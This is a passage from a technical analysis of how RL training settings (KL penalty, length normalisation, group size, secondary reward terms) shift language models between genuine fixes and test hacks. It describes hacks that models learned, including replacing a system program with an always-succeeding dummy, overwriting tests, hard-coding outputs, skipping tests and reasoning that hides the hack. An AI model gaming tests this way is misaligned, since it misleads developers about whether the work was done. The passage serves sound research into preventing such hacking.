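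In Yudelson and Ivanov's main synthetic environment, different problems ran their tests in different ways, which the two expected to rule out a universal hack. But every test was a command that returned exit code 0 if and only if the test succeeded, and both models found a universal hack. GPT-OSS, for example, learned to replace a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success, so it no longer mattered how a particular test worked.

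Surprisingly, this hack did not become dominant, although Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have in a longer run. GPT-OSS most often overwrote the test code or its data, or read the expected outputs and returned them, though neither method was possible on every problem. Kimi most often hard-coded the expected outputs.

The u − V formula suggests one reason why the universal hack didn't take over. For a hack that always passes, u is 1, so the average advantage is 1 − V. The models may already have been passing most problems with narrower hacks when they discovered the universal one. At a pass rate of 90%, the advantage is a fifth of what it is at 50%. The narrower hacks would also have already been more common. Yudelson and Ivanov don't report how often each hack appeared over time, so their results can't confirm this.

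The common hacks also show that a hack can be more or less universal. Hard-coded outputs differ from one problem to the next, but the network may learn hard-coding as a single method, as it may have done in Deng and colleagues' runs. Making hacks impossible to memorize may therefore slow their spread less than expected.

#### How far the hacking carried over

Both trained models attempted hacks much more often than the original models in new environments, including ImpossibleBench and a task where the model can cheat against the chess program Stockfish. In one new environment, the hacking rate rose steadily over training. The model mostly computed the answers before the timer started, rather than acquiring extra processors to speed up its calculations as the researchers had expected.

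In other cases, hacking carried over poorly. The models missed exploits that the researchers thought were obvious, even in an environment similar to some of the training ones. They often tried their first idea and then stopped. In a maze task, the model seldom searched the file system for the code that calculated its reward, but when it did, it exploited the code successfully. EleutherAI's fine-tuned models also differed in how often they used unfamiliar exploits without being prompted to.

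Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that their models learned a set of hacking methods and a mild tendency to use them, rather than a general drive to maximize reward. They also found almost no increase in other misbehaviour, such as sabotage or cooperation with malicious users. Their conclusion fits the results, but the training may have limited exploration in other ways. It included a slight length penalty, which could have discouraged long searches for exploits, and nearly all the environments involved software engineering.

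The comparison between the two models is less certain. Kimi was less likely to hack at the start of training, and the researchers had more trouble finding good training settings for it. It never found the hack in SWE-Fixer, a bug-fixing environment where GPT-OSS learned to change the test configuration to skip every test. Kimi's tendency to hard-code could therefore reflect which hacks it had time to find as much as any lasting difference between the models.

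## How the settings of the training algorithm shift the balance

The calculations so far have mostly used the plain GRPO update. Training software adds settings such as a KL penalty, a rule for averaging over tokens and a group size. None of them depends on whether a passing response is a fix or a hack, but some change which of the two becomes more common.

### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training maximizes the expected test reward minus β times the divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, give the standard solution to this problem. The best policy gives response y the probability

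π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference policy, r(y) is the test reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every passing response has a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies its reference probability by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z. That factor cancels when we compare a hack with a fix:

π*(hack) / π*(fix) = π_ref(hack) / π_ref(fix)

The hack share at the optimum is therefore the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. The table shows this for two reference policies that each pass 40% of the time.

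| β | Pass rate at the optimum | Hack share if the reference has 5% | Hack share if the reference has 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 5% | 95% |

The KL penalty keeps the share of hacks close to its level in the reference policy, whether that level is low or high. If the reference policy has already learned to hack from its fine-tuning data, the penalty makes the model being trained less likely to stop hacking.

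The formula preserves the relative probabilities of passing responses, but it favors approaches that pass more often. Suppose the reference policy attempts a hack 10% of the time, hacks pass 95% of the time and honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Passing hacks then make up 9.5% of all responses and passing honest attempts 18%, so hacks are 35% of the responses that pass. With a small β, nearly every response at the optimum passes, so the share of hacks among all responses rises from 10% to about 35%. Under the plain update, the same pass rates raised it to 98%.

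#### How strongly the penalty pulls

A real run may end far from this optimum. The penalty works like a deduction of β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward. If the ratio of hacks to fixes grows from 1:19 to 1:1, the deduction for a hack exceeds the deduction for a fix by β × ln 19, or about 2.9β. At β = 0.01 that is about 0.03, while the gap in reward between passing and failing is 1. While the policy still fails often, the advantage of the more frequent solution can easily outweigh this difference. The penalty matters more once almost everything passes, because the test reward then produces few updates and the penalty still applies.

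The formula also treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out reinforcement that spreads from other problems.

Plyusov and colleagues compared GRPO with and without a KL penalty on Qwen2.5-7B, using groups of eight. The penalty hardly changed average accuracy on mathematics problems, but it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 72.0%. We would expect this if the penalty preserved less common correct solutions. The problems had no test hacks, so the result doesn't show how the penalty affects the share of solutions that are hacks.

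Researchers can also use open models to test the formula on hacks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute replicated an Anthropic study in which models that learned to hack coding tasks also became misaligned in other ways. In their replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models consistently learned to hack but became more broadly misaligned only in some cases. The code is public, so researchers can train the same starting model at several values of β and check whether the hack share stays near its initial value.

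#### Why many runs leave it out

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the KL penalty is unnecessary when a rule-based check supplies the reward. A learned reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. They argue that a fixed rule does not have this limit and that dropping the penalty saves memory and computation.

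That argument is weaker for unit tests, because they are also most reliable for the kind of program their author expected. An early exit is unexpected, so the tests misjudge it. The reference rarely produces such responses, so the penalty would at least count against moving the policy towards them.

In their own method, Kim and colleagues use the policy from just before each update as the reference, instead of the original model. The formula then preserves the hack share from the previous step, so if chance raises the share in one step, nothing returns it to its original value.

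### Sampling with hints

When a model rarely passes, some training methods add hints to the prompt while sampling, then train the model as if it had responded without them. Kim and Barke (2026) show in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* that this can favor some passing responses over others that earn the same reward. Unless the software corrects for the hint, each response's reward is in effect multiplied by how much more likely the hint made that response.

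In the paper's example, a hint raises the probability of one correct response from 1% to 10% and lowers that of another from 4% to 2%. The effective rewards are 10 and 0.5, although the verifier gives both responses 1. If the first response were a fix and the second a hack, the fix's effective reward would be 20 times the hack's. A hint that drew attention to the test file could favour the hack instead.

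Hints can also weaken a KL penalty. If they make every rewarded response α times as likely, they amplify the reward by α but leave the penalty unchanged, so the penalty's strength relative to the reward falls to 1/α of what it was. Kim and Barke simulated this with exact gradients. For values of α above 1, the intended objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell, while the objective with the weakened penalty kept rising.

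### Dividing by length

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response and then over the group, so each token of response i gets a weight of A_i/|y_i|, where A_i is the response's advantage and |y_i| is its number of tokens. With an advantage of 1.29, each token gets a weight of about 0.032 in a 40-token hack and about 0.0032 in a 400-token fix.

Liu and colleagues found that GRPO's division of each response's loss by its length creates a bias towards short passing responses, and they removed the division in their variant, Dr. GRPO. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains that DAPO, another variant, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token with the same advantage has the same weight.

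Dividing by length can change which passing solution training favors. In the table-like policy, the push on a solution is proportional to its probability, and the division makes it proportional to probability over length. Suppose the network treats all fixes as one strategy with a probability of 30% and a length of 400 tokens, and the hack has a probability of 10% and a length of 40 tokens. Without the division, the fix gets three times as much push as the hack. With it, the pushes are proportional to 0.30/400 = 0.00075 for the fix and 0.10/40 = 0.0025 for the hack, so the hack gets more than three times as much push as the fix.

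When the two approaches pass at different rates, the effect is milder. Let h be the probability of attempting a hack, rH and rG the pass rates of hacks and honest attempts, and LH and LG their lengths. If length depends only on the approach, the gradient for the choice between them becomes

h(1 − h)(rH − rG) × [(1 − h)/LH + h/LG]

The expression in square brackets is always positive, so dividing by length changes how fast a hack spreads or disappears, but not which of the two happens. The division strengthens the push against short failures as well as the push toward short passes, so a short hack spreads faster if it usually passes and disappears faster if it usually fails.

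#### Are hacks actually shorter?

The experiments on length bias mostly compare passing with failing responses, and none of the results below compares fixes with hacks. Liu and colleagues found that their change stopped incorrect answers from growing steadily longer. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, incorrect answers tended to be longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO's averaging. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that GRPO tends to favour shorter responses when it trains only on passes and longer ones when it trains only on failures.

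The hacking experiments give only indirect evidence of whether the length bias favours hacks or correct solutions. An early exit is a single line of code, but the length of a response includes its reasoning. The model that Wang and colleagues rewarded for writing "else" stopped reasoning before its answer. In Countdown-Code, however, one model rewrote the check only after several failed attempts at the puzzle, so its response may have been longer than a quick correct solution. The bias could favour either, and researchers would have to compare the token counts of fixes and hacks in a given run to find out which.

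### Dividing by the standard deviation

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the weight that many training methods give to the update from one problem. For a problem with pass rate p, the weight is p(1 − p) in Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the group's mean reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes the weight √(p(1 − p)).

Dr. GRPO gives a problem with a 5% pass rate 0.19 times the weight of one with a 50% pass rate, while GRPO gives it 0.44 times the weight. Bay and Yearick describe the same effect as a change of objective. With large groups, GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the pass rate, instead of the average pass rate. Under this objective, a small increase in pass rate counts about 2.3 times as much at 5% as at 50%.

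The division treats a fix and a hack on the same problem alike. It affects the hack share because hacks are often a larger part of the passes on hard problems. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of two kinds of problem:

- a hard kind with a 5% pass rate, where 80% of passes are hacks
- a medium kind with a 50% pass rate, where 10% of passes are hacks

Hacks then account for 21% of the total reinforcement of passing responses in Dr. GRPO and 31% in GRPO. If the same hack works on both hard and medium problems, the extra reinforcement on the hard ones also makes it more common on the medium ones.

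These GRPO figures assume large groups. With eight responses per group, about two thirds of the groups on the hard problems contain no pass and have no effect. This lowers the relative weight of a hard problem from 0.44 to about 0.25, and hacks then supply about 24% of the push. The division also gives more weight to very easy problems, where hacks may be a small share of the passes, so its overall effect depends on the mix of problems.

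### Groups without a mixture of passes and failures

Groups in which all responses pass or all fail can make up most of a training run. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged 800 groups of four responses while training Qwen3.5-9B on grade-school mathematics. All four responses failed in 54.75% of the groups, and all four passed in 14.5%.

DAPO discards groups whose samples all pass or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. The discarded groups have zero advantage, so filtering doesn't directly favour fixes or hacks. It gives each step more comparisons between passing and failing samples, so whichever kind of solution is becoming more common probably does so in fewer steps. Filtering may also weaken a KL penalty, because in an all-pass group only the penalty can move the share of hacks back towards the reference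 model's, and discarding the group removes that effect.

Nie and colleagues instead keep the groups and change the baseline. They give every passing response an advantage of +1 and every failing one −1, regardless of the rest of the group. With groups of four, the average test accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for a version that subtracted the group's mean reward and divided by the standard deviation. With groups of eight, the accuracies were closer, at 85.8% and 81.7%.

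The researchers prove that updates from groups in which every response fails raise, on average, the chance that at least one response in a group passes. They didn't study hacks, but their analysis suggests that if the policy can pass a problem only by hacking, these updates make the hack more likely, though only slightly while it is rare.

All-pass groups also produce updates under the fixed baseline. Suppose a policy's solutions always pass, and 80% are early exits and 20% are fixes. A group with seven early exits and one fix moves the policy towards early exits, while a group with five early exits and three fixes moves it towards fixes. These changes cancel on average, but the share of early exits can still drift by chance after ordinary GRPO would have stopped changing it.

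### Group size

Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare solution, but they are also more likely to contain both passes and failures and so produce an update. Plyusov and colleagues' formula combines the two effects. For the policy from the earlier example, which passes 40% of the time, writes a particular fix 3% of the time and writes a hack 10% of the time, it gives these results:

| Group size | Groups that produce an update without the fix | Groups that produce an update without the hack |
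|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 36% |
| 4 | 74% | 52% |
| 8 | 77% | 41% |
| 16 | 61% | 19% |
| 32 | 38% | 3% |
| 64 | 14% | 0.1% |

At a size of 32, nearly every update includes the hack, but more than a third still don't include the fix. If the fix were more common than the hack, it would appear in more updates.

In language-model runs on mathematics, medium-sized groups were the worst at preserving rare correct answers. Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with groups of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The model solved 75.0% of problems at least once in 256 attempts when trained with groups of two, 64.1% with groups of eight and 70.1% with groups of 32. Accuracy on a single attempt rose steadily with group size, from 36.2% to 39.2%. Correct responses that had been rare in the base model also lost the most probability with groups of eight.

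Very large groups reduce the role of chance, but they don't remove the advantage of being common. The bandit experiments by Moya and colleagues used exact gradients, which correspond to infinitely large groups, and a hack share that started at 30% still grew. In Plyusov and colleagues' simulation, a group size of 131,072 preserved nearly all the probability of the correct actions, but they counted an action as preserved if its probability didn't fall. A fix that rises from 3% to 4% while a hack rises from 10% to 50% would count as preserved.

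### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. In its simplest form, it adds τ times the policy's entropy to the objective. The best policy then follows the same formula as with a KL penalty, except that the reference policy gives every response the same probability, so all passing responses end up equally likely, whatever their probabilities were before training.

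At the optimum, each incorrect response has exp(−1/τ) times the probability of a correct one. This factor is small but not zero when τ is small, although Lochab and colleagues state that for small enough τ the optimum spreads all its probability evenly over the correct responses.

Under this optimum, the hack share depends on how many distinct passing responses are hacks. That number is enormous, because a program that exits early can contain almost any valid code after the exit and still pass. A correct program can also be written in many ways, but an even spread over passing programs could still consist mostly of early exits followed by irrelevant code.

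Practical entropy bonuses are too weak to produce this extreme, and their measured effects vary. In Lochab and colleagues' runs, the bonus lowered the average diversity score among correct solutions from 0.182 to 0.154, but raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Plyusov and colleagues saw a larger gain, 5.4 points, over 256 attempts.

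Entropy is also a poor guide to the variety of passing programs. Decugis and colleagues trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter models on 25,000 competitive programming problems with pass/fail rewards. Entropy depended on the relative weights of successes and failures, and it didn't correlate with the chance of solving a problem within 100 attempts. Giving successes more weight made entropy fall faster, which they attribute to correct solutions being much more alike than failed ones. Programs that pass by exiting early are probably even more alike, so extra weight on successes might make a hack become dominant sooner, but the study didn't measure hacking.

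### Objectives that protect rare passing answers

Some methods try to stop a common solution from crowding out the others. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty when the policy's distribution over passing responses is uneven. In practice, the method redistributes the advantages within each group. If n responses pass, passing response i gets an advantage of n × A⁺ × w_i, where A⁺ is the ordinary advantage and

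w_i = (1 − τ)/n + τ × (1/π(y_i)) / Σ_j (1/π(y_j)), with the sum over the passing responses

τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three solutions in a group of eight pass: two copies of a hack that has a probability of 10%, and one fix that has a probability of 3%. GRPO gives each passing solution an advantage of 1.29. With the penalty at τ = 0.5, the fix gets 1.86 and each copy of the hack gets 1.01. The three advantages still add up to the same total, but the fix's share rises from 33% to 48%.

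If we swap the probabilities, so that the fix has 10% and the hack 3%, the hack gets the 1.86, because the formula uses only the test result and the policy's probabilities. We infer this from the formula, since Lochab and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems and didn't measure hacking.

Plyusov and colleagues' method, F-GRPO, multiplies all the advantages in a group by (1 − X/G)^γ, where X is the number of passes and G is the group size. With γ = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.94 for a group of eight with one pass and 0.35 for one with seven passes. This slows training on problems the policy already solves often, where a common solution would otherwise keep gaining probability. With groups of eight, F-GRPO raised the share of mathematics problems solved within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%, about the same as ordinary GRPO with groups of 32.

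F-GRPO gives relatively more weight to hard problems, as division by the standard deviation does, but it doesn't favour a rare response over a common one in the same group. In the example with two kinds of problem and large groups, hacks would supply 36% of the push towards passing responses with γ = 0.5 and 42% with γ = 1, compared with 31% in GRPO. F-GRPO is meant to protect rare correct answers, but it could therefore increase hacking if most passing responses to the hard problems are hacks. These figures are also calculated rather than measured, since Plyusov and colleagues trained on mathematics and logic problems.

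Moya and colleagues prove a limit on any correction that uses only the training record, meaning the prompts, responses, test rewards and quantities such as probabilities and gradients. Swapping the labels "fix" and "hack" among the passing responses doesn't change the record, so it doesn't change the correction either. If the correction makes hacks less likely under one labelling, it makes fixes less likely under the other. No such correction can therefore guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of fixes. The researchers note that this limit also applies to regularization such as a KL penalty.

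A setting can still help in a particular run if the developers know something about the starting hack share. Suppose a policy has one kind of fix and one kind of hack, and hacks make up 5% of its passes. At the ideal optimum, a KL penalty would keep the hack share at 5%, while a penalty for uneven use of the two would raise it to 50%. If the hack share started at 95%, the KL penalty would keep it there, while the uneven-use penalty would lower it to 50%.

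## How a small secondary reward term breaks the tie

Unlike the settings of the training algorithm, a second score in the reward can differ between a fix and a hack, even if nobody added it for that purpose. Training recipes often include a penalty for length, a bonus for correct formatting or a bonus for fast code. If s(y) is the second score of response y and w is its weight, the reward becomes

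R(y) = r(y) + w × s(y)

where r(y) is the test reward. Every response in the tied set has r(y) = 1, so for two passing responses

R(fix) − R(hack) = w × (s(fix) − s(hack))

Two passing responses get the same test reward, so only the second score determines which one earns more. The same is true when developers deliberately add a quality score or a penalty for detected hacks.

### Full strength when everything passes

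Suppose the weight is 0.1 and the second score is 0.6 for every fix and 0.5 for every hack. A fix then earns 1.06 and a hack earns 1.05. In a group of four fixes and four hacks, the mean is 1.055 and the standard deviation is 0.005. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so each fix gets an advantage of +1 and each hack gets −1. The test reward alone would have produced no update from this group.

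In a group of two fixes, two hacks and four failures that earn 0, the standard deviation is about 0.53 because the failures score far below the passes, so the same difference of 0.01 hardly matters. The table also shows the results with a weight of 0.001 and without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Group | Weight | Fix and hack, with division | Fix and hack, without division |
|---|---|---|---|
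| 4 fixes, 4 hacks | 0.1 | +1 and −1 | +0.005 and −0.005 |
| 4 fixes, 4 hacks | 0.001 | +1 and −1 | +0.00005 and −0.00005 |
| 2 fixes, 2 hacks, 4 failures | 0.1 | +1.01 and +0.99 | +0.53 and +0.52 |
| 2 fixes, 2 hacks, 4 failures | 0.001 | +1.00 and +1.00 | +0.50 and +0.50 |

Reducing the secondary term's weight doesn't weaken its effect in the all-pass group, because the standard deviation in the denominator of the advantage shrinks in proportion. The effect weakens only when the weight is so small that the small constant added to the denominator matters. If that constant is 0.000001, the weight has to fall to about 0.00002 before the advantages halve.

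The secondary term's effect jumps when every sample in a group passes. In a group with four fixes, three hacks and one failure, the advantages of a fix and a hack differ by about 0.03. If the failure becomes a fourth hack, they differ by 2. The chance that all eight samples pass is only 0.4% when the policy's pass rate is 50%, but it rises to 43% at a pass rate of 90% and 92% at 99%.

This changes how training affects a policy that already hacks most of the time. In a group of seven early exits and one fix, the second score above gives the fix +2.65 and each early exit −0.38. If the second score favoured the early exit instead, the signs would reverse, and training would keep removing the few remaining fixes after the test reward had stopped having any effect.

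The secondary reward term can also outweigh the effect of hacks being more common than fixes. In a group of one fix, six hacks and one failure, the hacks' advantages add up to about 2.2 and the fix gets 0.4, so in a tabular policy the log-odds of hacking over fixing increase by 1.8 units. An all-pass group of seven hacks and one fix lowers them by 5.3 units.

In practice, second scores vary among fixes and among hacks, which weakens the effect but doesn't make it depend on the weight. If fixes average 0.6 and hacks 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average advantages in an evenly split all-pass group are about +0.45 for fixes and −0.45 for hacks.

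Groups with nearly equal rewards are common in at least one other field. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports that such groups persisted throughout GRPO training of agents that operate phone apps, and tended to become more frequent. The paper counts a group's reward as nearly constant if its standard deviation is below 0.01. The all-pass group in the example, at 0.005, would fall below that threshold.

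### When the weight matters again

In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive the same cancellation for a length penalty in mathematics. They penalize the tokens a model uses to recheck an answer it has already reached. If every answer in a group is correct, the penalty's weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so it cancels out.

The results of their own GRPO runs still depended on the weight. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a weight of 0.0002 per redundant token led to 4.0% higher accuracy than 0.0005, but a 4.4% smaller reduction in length. Responses initially contained about 1,400 redundant tokens, so typical penalties started at about 0.28 and 0.70. Penalties that large also change the advantages in groups with both right and wrong answers, where the weight doesn't cancel.

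#### Removing the division

Without the division, a term with a tiny weight has a tiny effect everywhere. In *AMDKernelVault*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors) for AMD chips. The reward had several levels, and successful kernels of similar difficulty often earned nearly the same total. Training collapsed with the usual division, and removing it solved the problem. The researchers attribute the collapse to the division turning small differences in reward into large, unstable updates.

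Removing the division can also leave a term too weak to affect what the model learns. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. After ordinary GRPO, the model used the correct format 76% of the time, averaged over five runs. Without the division, it never used the correct format, although its tool-calling accuracy was nearly the same. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. Another possible cause is that groups whose responses differ only in format have much less influence on training without the division.

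#### Dropping all-pass groups or scaling each reward separately

Chang and colleagues prefer DAPO because it discards groups in which every solution passes. The length term then acts only in groups with both passes and failures, where its weight still matters. This depends on the filter checking correctness. If the filter checks whether total rewards are equal, the length term can give passing solutions different totals, and an all-pass group stays in training at full strength.

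In Chang and colleagues' runs, DAPO took 50 steps to reach the response length that GRPO reached in 600. They attribute the speed to a separate penalty for overlong responses, which their DAPO runs also included. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of dropping all-pass groups, and it may not contradict the idea that GRPO strengthens the effect of the secondary penalty.

Liu, Dong and colleagues propose GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately within the group and then applies the weights. In the all-pass example, the test reward contributes nothing and the second score contributes ±1 × 0.1. The gap between a fix and a hack is therefore 0.2 instead of 2, before a final rescaling across the whole batch.

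Liu, Dong and colleagues also varied the weight of a length reward in mathematics, which gave a reward of 1 to responses within 4,000 tokens. Under GRPO, lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME, a competition test, by less than half a percentage point, and the share rose clearly only at 0.25. But changing the weight had almost as little effect under GDPO, so the cancellation can't be the whole explanation. The researchers think the model optimizes for the length reward first because it is much easier to obtain than the correctness reward.

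### Length penalties

No experiment described here varied one of these terms and counted test hacks, so the direction of each term's effect is a prediction from the arithmetic.

A penalty on code length favours shorter passing programs. *MONA* (2025), a study of multi-step reward hacking, had a model write tests and then code. The reward was the fraction of those tests the code passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The penalty was between 0.2 and 1.0 for typical programs, and at 1.0 it cancelled the entire reward for passing every test.

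We can apply that penalty to the group of eight leap-year programs from the beginning, assuming the five failing programs are as long as the fix.

| Program | Characters | Reward | Advantage with the penalty | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine fix | 84 | 0.832 | +1.19 | +1.29 |
| Special-cased solution | 50 | 0.900 | +1.33 | +1.29 |
| Early exit | 44 | 0.912 | +1.35 | +1.29 |
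| Five failing programs | 84 each | −0.168 each | −0.77 each | −0.77 each |

The secondary term breaks the tie in favour of the hacks, but only slightly while most programs fail. When every program passes, as in a group of four fixes and four early exits, the fixes would get −1 and the early exits +1.

A length penalty can give a correct program a negative advantage even when another response in the group fails. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that this can happen to a correct response of above-average length when 15 of 16 responses are correct, because the advantages in a group must add up to zero. For example, a group might contain 14 early exits, one genuine fix and one failing program as long as the fix. With the penalty of 0.002 per character, the mean reward is 0.840. The fix gets a reward of 0.832 and an advantage of about −0.03, while each early exit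 gets an advantage of +0.28. Without the penalty, the fix and the early exits would all get +0.26.

The paper recommends choosing the penalty so that a top-scoring response of average length keeps a non-negative advantage. This protects the typical passing response, but if most of the group are early exits, that response is an early exit, and the longer fix can still get a negative advantage.

A per-character length penalty can favour a correct solution over a hack, because a program that hard-codes 20 large expected outputs may be much longer than the algorithm that computes them. If the penalty counts all tokens, including the reasoning, which solution it favours also depends on how many reasoning tokens the model generates before writing the hack. This penalty in the reward is separate from GRPO's division of the loss by response length, and a run can have both.

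#### A reward for staying under a limit

A length term can also be a threshold. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 24,000 coding problems, with the fraction of tests passed as the main reward. They added a length reward of 1 only if the code passed every test and the response stayed within a target length. A fully passing response therefore received a total reward of 2 if it was within the target length and 1 if it was longer.

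Making the length reward conditional on a full pass makes it purely a tie-breaker, because failing responses can't earn it and it ranks only the responses that pass every test. In the mathematics experiments, the unconditional version caused an early drop in correctness as the model quickly shortened its answers. The conditional version mostly avoided this drop.

The threshold gives all passing responses under the limit the same reward. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, a 300-token hack and a 3,000-token fix are tied, but a per-token penalty would favour the hack. The threshold favours hacking only on problems where a hack fits under the limit and an honest solution doesn't. There may be many such problems, since 74% of the starting model's responses on Apps, one of the coding benchmarks, were overlong. That fell to 5% after GRPO with this reward. The study didn't measure the share of hacks or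 whether the shortened programs were more likely to be hacks.

A hard cap on response length lowers the pass rate of long approaches, because a response that reaches the cap before giving a final answer fails. Unlike a secondary reward term, the cap doesn't rank passing responses. Chang and colleagues examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses that reached a cap of 8,192 tokens. On average across four mathematics benchmarks, 23% of these responses had already reached the correct answer in their reasoning. If honest attempts reach the cap before answering more often than hacks do, the cap raises the hack rate through its effect on pass rates.

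### Turns, tool errors and running time

Some rewards favour agents that finish in fewer turns. Liu, Huang and colleagues gave their model up to three turns to write a kernel and discounted each later turn by a factor of 0.6. In each turn, a kernel earned 0.4 for compiling and another 1.0 for giving correct results.

Suppose an honest attempt fails to compile in the first turn, compiles but gives wrong results in the second, and works in the third. Without any bonus for speed, it earns 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.36 × 1.4 ≈ 0.74. A hack that passes in the first turn earns at least 1.4. The discount therefore favours hacks when they take fewer turns than honest work, as in Thaman's log-search task, where o3 copied the grader's answers.

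The reward also contained a speed bonus. For a kernel that runs s times as fast as the reference, the bonus is

min(0.375 × (log₂ s)², 1.5)

A kernel that is twice as fast earns a speed reward of 0.375, and one that is four times as fast reaches the cap of 1.5, which exceeds the reward for correctness. A kernel that passed the correctness check while skipping most of the computation would probably be very fast. At four times the reference speed, it would earn 2.9 in total, while a genuine kernel with a speedup of 1.2 would earn about 1.43. That gap would favour the hack even without the division by the standard deviation. Liu, Huang and colleagues report that results were not very sensitive to the cap, but they didn't measure hacking.

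Penalties for errors are harder to predict. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, trained small models to fix bugs in code repositories. Besides a test reward of 0 or 1, they used two penalties in each turn:

- up to 0.5 for a response of more than 2,048 tokens
- 0.5 for an invalid action or certain tool and execution errors

They capped the sum at 0.25 per turn and applied it to the advantages of the tokens in that turn. An honest agent that runs failing code to find a bug may trigger the error penalty repeatedly, while an agent that overwrites a test may never trigger it. But a command that the system rejects brings an additional penalty, which could discourage attempts to edit protected files.

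This recipe samples only one response per bug, so there are no all-pass groups. It rescales advantages across the tokens of a whole batch, so the penalties shouldn't get the sudden boost described above as long as the batch contains failures on other bugs. Ruan and colleagues trained versions without one or both penalties and compared them by the share of attempts that passed the tests, which counts fixes and hacks alike.

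### Format and language rewards

Format rewards score properties that any response can have, such as placing the reasoning between the right tags. While the policy is still learning the format, the term favours whichever approach keeps to it more reliably. Once the policy has learned it, every response in a group gets the same format score, so the term no longer affects their ranking.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* used such a term in runs where test hacks did spread. The reward was

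4 × (1 if the tests pass) × (1 if the response has a complete reasoning block) + format score

The format score is the average of four checks: an opening tag, a closing tag, exactly one matched pair, and reasoning placed before the code. A passing response receives a reward of 5 if its format is perfect and 4.75 if its only error is placing the reasoning after the code. In a group where the other seven responses receive 5, the response with 4.75 gets an advantage of −2.65. A program that passes the tests without a complete reasoning block loses all 4 points for passing.

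A reward like this may discourage hacks that skip the reasoning, such as the one learned by the model that Wang and colleagues rewarded for writing "else". It doesn't stop a model from writing a reasoning block and then hacking. Hacking emerged in all four models that the researchers trained after teaching them facts about the test environment. In two of them, nearly all the reasoning blocks that came with a hack either didn't mention it or presented it as legitimate. Those blocks still received the full format score, which depends only on the tags and their position. The format term was the same in every run, so the results don't show whether it made hacking more or less common.

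A language-consistency reward resembles a format reward. DeepSeek scored R1's reasoning by the share of words in the target language and added this score directly to the accuracy reward. If the long reasoning behind a genuine fix contains 3% foreign words and the short reasoning behind a hack contains none, the hack earns 0.03 more. That difference is negligible in a group with both passing and failing solutions. But in an all-pass group split evenly between such fixes and hacks, GRPO would divide by the group's small standard deviation, giving each fix an advantage of −1 and each hack +1. The hacks would stop earning more once the model wrote consistently in one language.

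### Partial credit for tests passed

Partial credit replaces the pass/fail reward with the fraction of tests that a program passes. This ranks failing programs, but it doesn't break the tie between fixes and hacks that pass every test, because they all still earn 1.

Partial credit for passing some of the tests can still affect the hack rate, because it raises the average reward of honest attempts that nearly work. In the earlier example of a hard problem, hacks passed 95% of the time and honest attempts 20%. If failed honest attempts pass half the tests on average and failed hacks pass none, the average reward for honest attempts is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The gap in favour of hacking shrinks from 0.75 to 0.35, so hacking still grows, but about half as fast. A special-cased program that passes some of the tests also gets partial credit, which would reduce this benefit.

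Wu and colleagues, who rewarded their X-Coder models for the fraction of tests passed, argue that partial credit also softens the effect of wrong tests. A wrong expected output lowers a correct program's score a little instead of failing it. All eight responses to a problem are run on the same tests, so an error that lowers every score equally cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. They acknowledge that the error doesn't cancel out when it affects some solutions more than others. This happens when a hack returns the wrong expected output.

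If a problem has 20 tests, one of which expects a wrong answer, a group might contain four correct programs that pass 19 tests, one hack that passes all 20, and three buggy programs that pass six.

| Program | Advantage under pass/fail | Advantage under partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (4) | −0.38 each | +0.74 each |
| Hack (1) | +2.65 | +0.90 |
| Buggy (3) | −0.38 each | −1.29 each |

With partial credit, the update reinforces the correct programs instead of discouraging them, although the hack still gets the largest advantage. This improvement depends on the group also containing buggy programs. If the group contained only four correct programs and four hacks, the rewards would be 0.95 and 1, and the normalized advantages would be −1 for the correct programs and +1 for the hacks, the same as under pass/fail.

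## Reward terms meant to separate fixes from hacks

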